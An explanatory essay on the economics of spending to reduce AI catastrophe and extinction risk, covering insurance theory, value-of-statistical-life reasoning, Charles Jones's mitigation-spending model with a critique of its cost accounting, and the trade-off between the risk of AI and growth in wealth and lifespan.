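# Insuring against low-probability AI catastrophe: how tail-risk reasoning works and why the scenarios are hard to picture

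## What it means to insure against an AI catastrophe

The insurance argument is that a small chance of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) justifies accepting a sure loss now to reduce that chance. Economists, philosophers and some government officials have made versions of it, usually by comparison with a household that buys fire insurance without ever expecting a fire. The catastrophes range from attacks or accidents that kill many people to human extinction, and the losses range from money spent on research to slower development of the technology. The comparison relies on a good deal of economic theory, part of which fails when the risk is to the whole species rather than one house.

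### A household and its fire policy

Suppose a household has wealth of $500,000, including a $400,000 house, and each year has a 0.1% chance of losing the house to fire. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For this household it is 0.999 × $500,000 + 0.001 × $100,000, or $499,600, so the expected loss is $400 a year. An owner who cared only about expected value would pay at most $400 a year for full cover. Insurers must charge more than that because they have staff to pay, yet many owners still buy insurance.

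Expected utility explains why. Utility measures how much good an amount of wealth does its owner, and most economists assume that an extra dollar does less good to someone who already has many. A logarithm captures this simply: each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Without insurance, the household's expected utility is

0.999 × ln(500,000) + 0.001 × ln(100,000) = ln(500,000) − 0.001 × ln(5) ≈ 13.1208.

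With full insurance at a premium P, the household has 500,000 − P whatever happens, and its utility is ln(500,000 − P). The two are equal when

P = 500,000 × (1 − 5^(−0.001)) ≈ $804.

The owner would therefore pay up to about $804 to remove an expected loss of $400, and any price between the two leaves both owner and insurer better off. Economists call this risk aversion, which means preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same expected value. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, a paper in the American Economic Review, shows that a person's readiness to take up insurance fully characterizes their risk aversion.

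The premium is double the expected loss because the loss is large relative to the owner's wealth; its rarity hardly matters. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by one of its ministers, puts the annual chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300. At those odds, the expected loss rises to $1,333 and the highest acceptable premium to about $2,675, which is still double. At the original 0.1%, the owner would pay $4.02 to insure against a $4,000 loss, when the expected loss is $4. If a fire would leave the household with $5,000, the owner would pay about $2,297, when the expected loss is $495. Risk aversion matters most when a loss comes close to ruin, which is why people who worry about extreme outcomes find the insurance comparison attractive.

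The fire policy is less reliable as a description of how people behave. Individuals also rely on luck, although the Australian Treasury lecture contrasts their insurance against car accidents and burglary with societies' reliance on luck where extinction is concerned. *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012) reported that only 17% of California's homeowners had earthquake insurance, and *The Economics of Catastrophes* (Zeckhauser, 1996) noted that people often decline disaster cover even at subsidized prices. Some of them have good reasons, since the price may be too high for their own level of risk. The fire policy is best taken as a model of what a consistent buyer would do.

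### Transfer, smaller losses and prevention

In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three activities that people commonly call insurance. Market insurance transfers a loss to others, self-insurance makes the loss smaller, and self-protection makes it less likely. A household might use a fire insurance policy for the first, a fireproof safe for the second and new wiring for the third. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) gives examples of the last two from computer security, where backups and recovery plans limit the damage of an attack, while firewalls and staff training lower the chance that one succeeds.

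Prevention reduces how much must be set aside to prepare for a disaster. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year. Dikes fifteen feet tall would cut this to one year in eleven. To have a pound of stored food in a flood year, the island must set aside a pound each dry year without the dikes, but only a tenth of a pound with them. A government that runs prevention and preparation separately will miss this benefit, and in the model it may stop building dikes altogether. Ihori and McGuire think real governments also put too much effort into cushioning disasters and too little into making them less likely.

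Unlike a fire policy, prevention pays nothing if the loss happens anyway. Suppose new wiring would halve the household's risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected loss falls by $200, and the owner with logarithmic utility would pay up to about $401 for the wiring. If the owner pays that and the house still burns, they have $99,599 left, instead of the $100,000 they would have had without the wiring. Because prevention makes the worst outcome slightly worse as well as less likely, a more cautious person does not always spend more on it. Chong cites a 1985 result by Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt that risk aversion has a less robust effect on self-protection than on self-insurance. But *Comparative risk aversion in two periods* proves, for a model with saving over time, that more risk-averse people do invest more in self-protection when the chance of loss is small enough. This low-probability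 case is the relevant one for AI catastrophe, though governments may not know the probabilities, as the model assumes decision-makers do.

### Why nobody can pool extinction

An insurer can sell the fire policy for little more than $400 because it sells many. If it insures a million such houses and the fires are independent, it should expect 1,000 fires a year, and the count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. A premium of $440 from each owner covers 1,100 fires. This pooling turns a gamble that could ruin one household into a predictable expense shared by a million. Zeckhauser illustrates the benefit with $1 billion of damage, which causes much misery if 100,000 people lose $10,000 each but is of minor consequence if every American loses $4.

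This works only if the houses burn independently of one another. Suppose the million houses stand in one dry forest and either all burn or none do, again with a 0.1% chance of fire each year. Each owner faces the same risk as before and would still pay up to $804. The insurer, however, collects $440 million a year and would owe $400 billion if the forest burned, about 900 years of premiums. It could survive the fire only by passing most of the risk to investors who live elsewhere.

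When a disaster strikes everyone, nobody is left unharmed to cover the losses. Zeckhauser observed that neither insurance nor lawsuits for damages would have worked for a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Extinction is the extreme case, since it would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Even if someone could pay, money would not replace what was lost. A payout makes up for the loss of a house because it can buy another. Cook and Graham pointed out that Ehrlich and Becker's theory dealt with goods of that kind, and that there was no equivalent theory for things without a perfect substitute.

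"Insuring" against extinction can only mean preventing it. Making the disaster less severe helps only if it lets some people survive, in which case it has also prevented extinction. Smaller catastrophes leave options besides prevention. Ordinary insurance can cover some AI losses if they meet conditions like those in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which include randomness and a probability that someone can assess.

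Insurance can make sense for someone who faces a risk only once. The homeowner is in that position, and the reason for paying $804 came from the owner's utility, not from the insurer's portfolio. Some critics therefore go too far when they reject the whole comparison because an insurer manages a portfolio and humanity gets only one chance. The insurer's ability to pool risks explains only the price. Competition among insurers keeps a premium somewhere near the expected loss, but nothing does the same for the cost of prevention. Halving a risk might cost a hundredth of what it is worth or a hundred times as much.

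A better objection is that lives may not be valued the way money is. The owner pays double the expected loss because each dollar matters more when they have fewer left, but many moral views hold that the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. On such a view, nothing corresponds to the extra $404 the owner pays above the expected loss. The case for reducing a risk to human lives then has to rest on expected value alone, which is a different argument from the one for fire insurance, though it may well be enough given the number of lives.

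### Kinds of risk and kinds of ignorance

Tail risk is the chance of an outcome at the far end of a distribution, rare but very harmful. The harms come in two kinds. A catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss, from which recovery is possible. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. The Australian Treasury lecture expresses the difference with a standard measure of social welfare:

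W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt.

E is the expected value, c_t is consumption at time t, u is the utility of that consumption, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future. S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A catastrophe lowers consumption for some years. An existential catastrophe that causes extinction sets S_t to 0 permanently, so every later term is zero.

Ignorance also comes in degrees. Insurers can calculate the odds of a house fire because they have long records of past fires. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the possible outcomes are known but there is no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Deep ambiguity is worse because even the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. According to the lecture, nobody a century ago worried about nuclear weapons, climate change or rogue superintelligence, so a list of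 risks made then would have left them out.

Mitigation covers spending or rules that lower either the probability or the severity of a catastrophe. Economists use a separate term, precaution, which *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues) defines as action against potential harm when present knowledge is limited and may improve. Much of what people propose for AI is precaution in this sense. Unlike the fire policy, it raises the question of whether to act now or wait for better information.

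### From asteroids to AI

People first made this argument about other dangers. Its best-known early statement is *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) by Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law. Posner dealt with events that threaten all or a very large part of the world's population, according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005), an account of a talk he gave at that Washington research institute. He thought the public neglected these events partly because of an "imagination cost", meaning that they seem too weird to take seriously.

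The book concentrates on asteroids, particle accelerator accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. It mentions superintelligent machines but sets them aside because, as Parson (2007) explains in the review *The Big One*, Posner thought they were decades of scientific advance away from being a real threat. The blogger Peter (2005), in the review *Catastrophe*, was disappointed at how little attention AI received.

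Posner worked backward from what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster, dividing that amount by the loss the disaster would cause to get the probability that the spending implies. In the asteroid case, as Parson reports it, annual spending was about $4 million. A two-kilometer asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. (Such figures come from the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut.) The implied probability is roughly 1 in 800 million a year. The estimated probability was much higher, about 1 in 250,000, so Posner concluded that society was spending too little.

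The result depends on what counts as spending. For a plague attack that kills 100 million Americans, Posner divided $2 billion of research spending by a loss of $1 quadrillion and got an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such an attack, and guessed that a full count would imply a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The asteroid conclusion is more reliable because the gap there is a factor of thousands and the probability is based on observation.

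In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to climate change, using fat-tailed distributions, in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly as they get worse. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie argued for spending to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics. By 2025 economists had turned to AI. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, estimated what a society would give up to avoid extinction by AI, and Charles Jones modeled how much it should spend on reducing that risk.

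### The argument in four premises

Stripped of its examples, the insurance argument runs as follows.

1. There is some probability p that AI causes a catastrophe, or an existential catastrophe, within a given period.
2. The loss L would be very large.
3. Some available measure would lower the probability by an amount Δp.
4. The measure costs less than the reduction is worth. In the simplest case, its cost C is less than Δp × L.

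Therefore society should pay C now, even if the catastrophe will probably never happen.

The period in premise 1 matters because a small annual risk adds up. *Public policy towards catastrophe* (Posner 2008) cites an official estimate that New Orleans faced a 0.33% chance of its great flood in any one year, which comes to almost 10% over thirty years. The period also matters when comparing costs with losses. *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner 2006) gives the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. Warning systems and public education would pass the test in premise 4. Moving people away from the coast would save more lives, but outside the most exposed areas it would probably fail the test, because its annual cost would exceed the annual loss it prevents.

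The right amount to spend on reducing a risk depends on how much the spending lowers the probability, as well as on p and L. Public debate tends to focus on p and L, and Parson's main complaint about Posner's method was that their product alone does not settle how much to spend. If no measure can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on reducing it is zero, however terrible the risk. If a cheap measure removes it entirely, the right amount may be far below p × L. Parson gives a formula for the cases in between. If raising spending by 1% always lowers the probability by about a%, the best level of spending is a × p × L, with p taken at that level of spending. When a is 0.1, for example, society should spend a tenth of the remaining expected loss. Posner's rule of thumb is exact only when a equals 1.

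Telescopes and orbital mechanics give some idea of what a measure against asteroids would achieve, but there is less to go on for AI. Under Knightian uncertainty, there is no well-founded p to put into premise 1. The Australian Treasury lecture treats this as a reason for more mitigation, since nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. That argument has some force where a measure clearly helps, but deep ambiguity makes it harder to know whether a measure helps. A rule that blocks one pathway (a specific chain of events from AI systems to catastrophe) may do nothing about pathways that nobody has thought of, and could even make one of them more likely.

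## How much a one percent risk of extinction is worth preventing

The insurance argument needs a price for small chances of death to compare the cost of a measure with the risk it removes. Governments already use such a price in rules on road safety and pollution. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), applies it to AI and concludes that spending at least 1% of gross domestic product (GDP) every year is worthwhile in most cases, even if future generations count for nothing. That conclusion depends on how much risk the money would remove, which nobody knows, and on a step in the model that understates the cost of the spending.

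### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL), which Posner used in his asteroid calculation, is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die, and together they would pay $10 million, so the VSL is $10 million. This is not the price of any particular person's life or an amount that anyone has offered to escape certain death, and very few people could pay that much.

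Economists estimate these amounts by asking people, or by observing how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs and what households spend on smoke detectors. The results vary. The EPA guide recommends $7.4 million in 2006 prices, while the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for 2025.

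Multiplying a risk by $10 million to value its removal suits small risks. According to the EPA, its rules typically reduce people's annual risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years comes to about 1 in 1,000 a year, at the top of that range. A 40-year-old American has about a 19 in 10,000 chance of dying in the current year, according to The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions*, so an extinction risk of this size would raise that person's risk of dying this year by roughly half. For much larger risks, the method gives impossible answers. Removing a 10% risk, for example, would be worth $1 million to each person, which most people do not have.

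### Jones's model

Jones starts with a rough estimate. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next twenty years, people might reasonably spend 5% of GDP a year to avoid it. This assumes the money removes the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending may not remove all of it.

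A single representative person has income y and divides it between consumption c and mitigation x. A period of T years then ends with a one-time danger of extinction, whose probability δ(x) falls as x rises. If the person survives, the rest of their life is worth V. They choose x to maximize

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, where c + x = y.

Here u is the utility of consumption and β discounts the future. V covers only the person's own remaining years. The model also assumes that AI development will go ahead, whereas Jones asked in an earlier paper how much risk would be worth accepting for faster growth.

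At the best level of spending, another dollar does equal good in either use:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the amount by which one more dollar of mitigation lowers the risk, multiplied by the value of the life at stake. Jones rearranges this into a product of three factors:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v.

In Jones's formula, s is the share of income spent on mitigation, η is effectiveness (the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%), δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. The formula is close to Parson's a × p × L, which also multiplies effectiveness, probability and loss. Jones tries values that look low, with effectiveness at 0.01 and the risk at 1%. He sets the value of life at 180, since $10 million is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000.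 The product is 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of GDP could be right.

In reality, effectiveness changes as spending grows. Jones therefore gives the risk a definite shape (leaving out population, which the model sets to 1):

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending cannot reduce the first term, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀. The second term, the removable risk, shrinks by a constant fraction with each additional dollar. To set α, the speed of this decline, Jones asks what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on mitigation. This fraction, ξ, gives α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

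### From 60% to 15.8%

The baseline assumes a 1% risk, half of it removable, with the danger arriving after ten years. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, which lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones states in slides from August 2025.

The typical person in the model is 40 years old and expects to live another 40 years. They will have 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of their life from $10 million to $7.5 million. After discounting, this is worth roughly 120 years of consumption, so avoiding a one percent risk of losing it is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Only half of the risk can be removed, so the person would pay 0.6 years of consumption, or 60% of one year's GDP, to remove that half.

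To turn this into a spending plan, Jones first uses an approximation:

s ≈ willingness to pay − 1 / (ξT) = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.

That would mean spending 40% of GDP every year for a decade. The exact solution is 15.8%. Most of the difference comes from diminishing returns, which the approximation understates by replacing e^(αx) with 1 + αx. The two are close when αx is small, but at 40% of GDP αx is at least 2, and e² is about 7.4 while 1 + 2 is 3. Restoring the exponential, with the exact value of α, lowers the answer to about 21%. The approximation also assumes that a dollar of consumption is equally valuable however much a person has already given up. With the utility function Jones uses, someone who has given up 15.8% of their consumption values the next dollar about 40% more than before, which lowers the answer from 21% to 15.8%. Spending 15.8% would remove two-thirds of the removable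 risk and leave a total risk of 0.67%.

Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3 |
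| VSL of $15 million | 20.2 |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

For the last row, Jones adds a future population as large as today's. He values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, because these people have yet to be born. Even this very limited concern for the future nearly doubles the spending.

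Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the assumptions at random, with the risk ranging from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove ranging from none to all. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. Adding the future generation raised the average to 18.4% and cut the share of zeros to 15.0%. Because nobody has evidence that every value in the ranges Jones chose is equally likely, the shares of runs are not the probability that spending is worthwhile.

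The zeros follow a simple rule. The best spending is zero when

ξT × willingness to pay < 1.

In that case, even the first dollar spent buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline, the left side is 5 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk is 0.1% and nothing else changes, the willingness to pay falls to 6% of a year's GDP and the left side to 0.3, so the person should spend nothing. The same is true at the baseline risk if the measure is one-fifth as effective, which lowers the left side to 0.6. Jones's model rules out spending on small enough risks or weak enough measures because the loss is no larger than the value of present lives, whereas in Weitzman's work on climate, an unbounded loss can make very small probabilities decisive.

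### Counting all ten years of spending

The baseline plan costs more than the reduction in risk is worth. A year's GDP is about $86,000 per person. If spending that much lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.75%, the reduction is worth only $25,000 per person, at $10 million a life. The model's plan costs even more, since spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of a year's GDP. A person would pay only 60% of a year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk.

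The cause is a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but x is a share of income the person gives up in each of ten years. The risk function includes the effect of all ten years of spending, while the utility function includes the cost of only one. Jones's rough estimate of 5% avoids this problem because it spreads a single $100,000 over twenty years.

Counting the full cost changes the solution as much as dividing the risk by ten would. Jones's answer of 15.8% therefore applies to a risk of 10%, and the answer of 8.3% to a risk of 5%. For a 1% risk, the right answer is zero, which is what Jones gives for 0.1%. Under the corrected rule, spending should be zero when ξ × willingness to pay is below 1, and in the baseline that product is 0.3. Without the approximation, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, or 60 cents at the Department of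 Transportation's current value of a statistical life. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are also too high.

With this correction, the best spending falls to zero in every row of the table except the last, which counts one future generation and still gives about 5% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk and the baseline effectiveness, the case for spending therefore depends on concern for future people, which Jones presents as an optional addition to a case that self-interest already makes.

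Self-interest could still justify some spending if the first dollars reduce risk more than the baseline assumes. Jones's product of three factors gives 0.18% of GDP after the same correction, or about $56 billion a year for the United States. The result stays above zero because a constant η makes the first dollars extremely effective, while the exponential curve does not.

### How much risk money removes

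Jones gives no evidence for the baseline value of ξ, and none seems to exist. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard, meaning the monthly chance of a catastrophe. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among serving customers, safety research and developing stronger systems. Under assumptions fitted to a forecasting group's judgments, the company could halve the hazard every 2.9 months by putting all its computing power into safety research. If that research were a quarter as productive, each halving would take almost a year.

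The companion paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company whose customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received while AI advances from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts. The company uses the freed computing power for safety research, most of it early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. In Jones's baseline, lowering the risk by a quarter takes a whole year's GDP. Gan calls these results a conditional scenario, and the same description fits Jones's, because both depend on an assumed productivity for safety work.

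In the August slides, Jones says that spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, such a program would spend $1 trillion. At $10 million for each of 330 million Americans, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth $33 trillion, so the program would pay for itself, before discounting, if it lowered the risk by 0.03 points, from 1% to 0.97%. On the baseline curve, $1 trillion would lower the risk by only about 0.011 points. Real programs could do better, since the first money would go to the most promising work. They could also do worse if there were too few capable researchers to hire, or if the results also helped companies build more dangerous systems.

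Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones favors spending at least $310 billion a year and quotes him as saying that the right number "is way bigger than anything we're spending now." The claim that spending should be much higher than it is now is easier to defend than the $310 billion figure. To justify spending $310 billion a year, the program would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points over ten years, which is nearly a tenth of a 1% risk.

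### The comparison with Covid

Jones also makes an argument that doesn't rely on a model. Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their economic activity to avoid it. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice seems reasonable. At the same ratio, a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. The annual figure is close to Jones's minimum of 1%, and the calculation accounts for the cost correctly.

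Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the best amount. The comparison also has a larger problem, which is that it again leaves out effectiveness. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the lost output, and judging the sacrifice requires knowing how many more would have died without it. An earlier study by Hall, Jones and Klenow found that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a death rate of 0.44%, but that figure is for escaping the danger altogether. People who stayed at home also protected themselves directly, whereas money for AI safety protects everyone equally, so each person can leave it to others to pay.

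Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raised related doubts when discussing the paper at a 2025 conference. In the slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praised Jones for taking on an important problem despite the lack of data. But Lashkari argued that Covid deaths were identifiable and the costs of responding were well defined, while the AI danger is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. Lashkari suggested climate change as another parallel, with more predictable trends and more concrete disasters. The slides also put total US investment in AI at the time at about 1% of GDP, so Jones's minimum would have roughly matched it.

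Some of Lashkari's questions are about harms other than death, which a VSL cannot price. An AI catastrophe might leave people without work, or under the control of whoever owned the technology. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects instead that work such as Jones's assumes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm humans. If it might not, δ₀ should be lower.

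Lashkari also asked whether society should average over the possible probabilities. A cautious planner might instead consider a range of probabilities and choose the action with the best result in the worst case. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, this planner acts as though the risk were 5%, which favors spending. But the planner may be just as unsure whether mitigation works. If the worst case is a high risk that spending cannot reduce, the same rule favors spending nothing.

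### Whether future generations are needed

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already use. Longtermists, people particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, often argue that extinction would be terrible mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument would justify more than a democracy could act on. If the loss of the future is overwhelmingly bad, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people alive today for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would not accept this, so Shulman and Thornley try to justify a large increase in spending without relying on the longtermist argument.

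They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. From published estimates, mostly based on judgment, they calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years, or about 1.85% per decade. Since the world population is under 9 billion, this gives each American about a 1% chance of dying in a global catastrophe during the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

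Shulman and Thornley's proposed program would cost less than $400 billion over the decade, and they expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 lives in the United States on average. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $7 million, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and they discount at 7% a year. The benefit is still $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With what they consider more realistic assumptions (a 0.5-point reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

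Most of this arithmetic is deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-point reduction is an assumption. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match what we know about ours, and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and acknowledge that a full defense would need more detail. On their cautious figures, the program breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about 1 world in 1,600, which leaves some margin for error, but not much. If the government instead values lives as health services often do, at $100,000 for each year of healthy life, the benefit is $412 billion, barely above the cost.

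Nearly all of the program's money also goes to pandemic defenses, including $122 billion for a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater, while AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley can defend the pandemic spending without forecasting anything unprecedented, because disasters on the scale of Covid, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, seem to happen about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but $10 billion would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one by about 1 in 65,000. That is a persuasive reason to fund research on this scale, provided that the research does not raise the risk by speeding up AI development. It does not show that spending thirty times as much every year would also be worth the cost.

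Different assumptions about effectiveness also explain why spending is justified without counting future generations in Shulman and Thornley's analysis but not under the corrected version of Jones's baseline. Shulman and Thornley expect the first $400 billion to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, while on Jones's curve it would lower the risk by about 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth as much. If they are right, the interests of present people are enough to justify a substantial program, but if Jones's baseline is right, those interests do not justify spending even the first dollar at a 1% risk.

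Shulman and Thornley argue that leaving out future people makes little difference, because the most effective ways to reduce existential risk already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Once those are in place, further measures would also reduce the risk by less than they would on their own. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other lowers it by only a quarter of a point.

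Some projects, such as refuges in which a small group could survive and rebuild, do almost nothing for most people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If Americans were willing to contribute $5 each per year on average, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Future people count in this calculation only as much as present people are willing to pay for them, so someone who thinks future lives matter in their own right will find the amount arbitrary.

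Ordinary cost-benefit analysis also treats a 1% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 1% of the population, because the expected number of deaths is the same. In a set of slides, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Many people would say it is worse, even if they care little about the distant future, because it ends every family, language and project at once. That is a reason to spend more than these calculations imply, but we can't use a VSL to calculate how much more.

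Shulman and Thornley argue on practical grounds that governments need only extend a familiar method to a neglected danger. But governments' use of that method is less secure than it was when they wrote. Feldscher (2026) reported in January, in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, that the agency would stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets air pollution limits. A government that no longer puts a monetary value on preventing deaths from air pollution is unlikely to start doing so for deaths from AI.

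Their $400 billion also covers only what the government would spend on equipment, research and staff. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how AI develops. When they slow it down, people lose some of its benefits, including medical advances that could save lives, and neither calculation subtracts that loss.

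## When the price of safety is slower AI progress

Slowing or refusing AI could mean losing growth and medical progress worth far more than any safety research budget. Economists and philosophers have asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits of advanced AI, and their answers range from about 1 in 90,000 to 97%. The answers differ mostly because of different assumptions about the value of extra wealth, AI's effect on how long people live, and whose lives count.

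### Ten percent growth and a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth in consumption to 10% a year, about five times the usual American rate, but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. They should stop when another year of growth no longer makes up for another year of danger, which happens when

v(c) = g / δ.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at $250,000 and puts consumption at $40,000 a year, so v is about 6 today. If growth is 10% and the annual risk is 1%, g / δ is 10. People should then use the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

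How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm from the fire insurance example, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. The value of life then rises so slowly that people should keep the AI running for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much as today and have run a 33% total risk of extinction. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before, and people should stop after 4.5 years, when they consume 57% more than today and have run a 4% total risk.

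If the annual risk is 2%, g / δ is only 5, and the average American should never switch the AI on. Poorer people might disagree, because an extra dollar is worth more to them. If γ is 2, anyone who consumes less than about $34,000 a year would still want to use it for a while.

Jones's second model puts all the danger at the start. The AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability δ, or works safely from then on. With γ at 2, the utility of a year is

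u(c) = 7 − 1/c,

where today's consumption is 1 and death has a utility of 0. Life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half of which reflects a 1% annual death rate. Without the AI, consumption grows at 2%, and the future is worth

7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325.

With the AI, if it works safely, the future is worth

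7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7.

The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk, δ, is 4.9%. Even if consumption became infinite immediately, the value of the future would rise only to 350 and the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

### Longer lives

An AI that powerful might also cure diseases. Suppose it halves the death rate to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In the worked example, the value of the future with AI becomes

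7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458,

and the acceptable risk jumps to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can offset a risk of death much more easily. The table gives the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in each of Jones's cases.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
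|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

The figures that include longer lives are based on the assumption that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine or safer kinds of AI would lower it to 0.75% anyway, the acceptable risk in the worked example falls from 29% to about 18%. Medical progress is therefore a reason to accept the risk only to the extent that safer methods can't achieve it.

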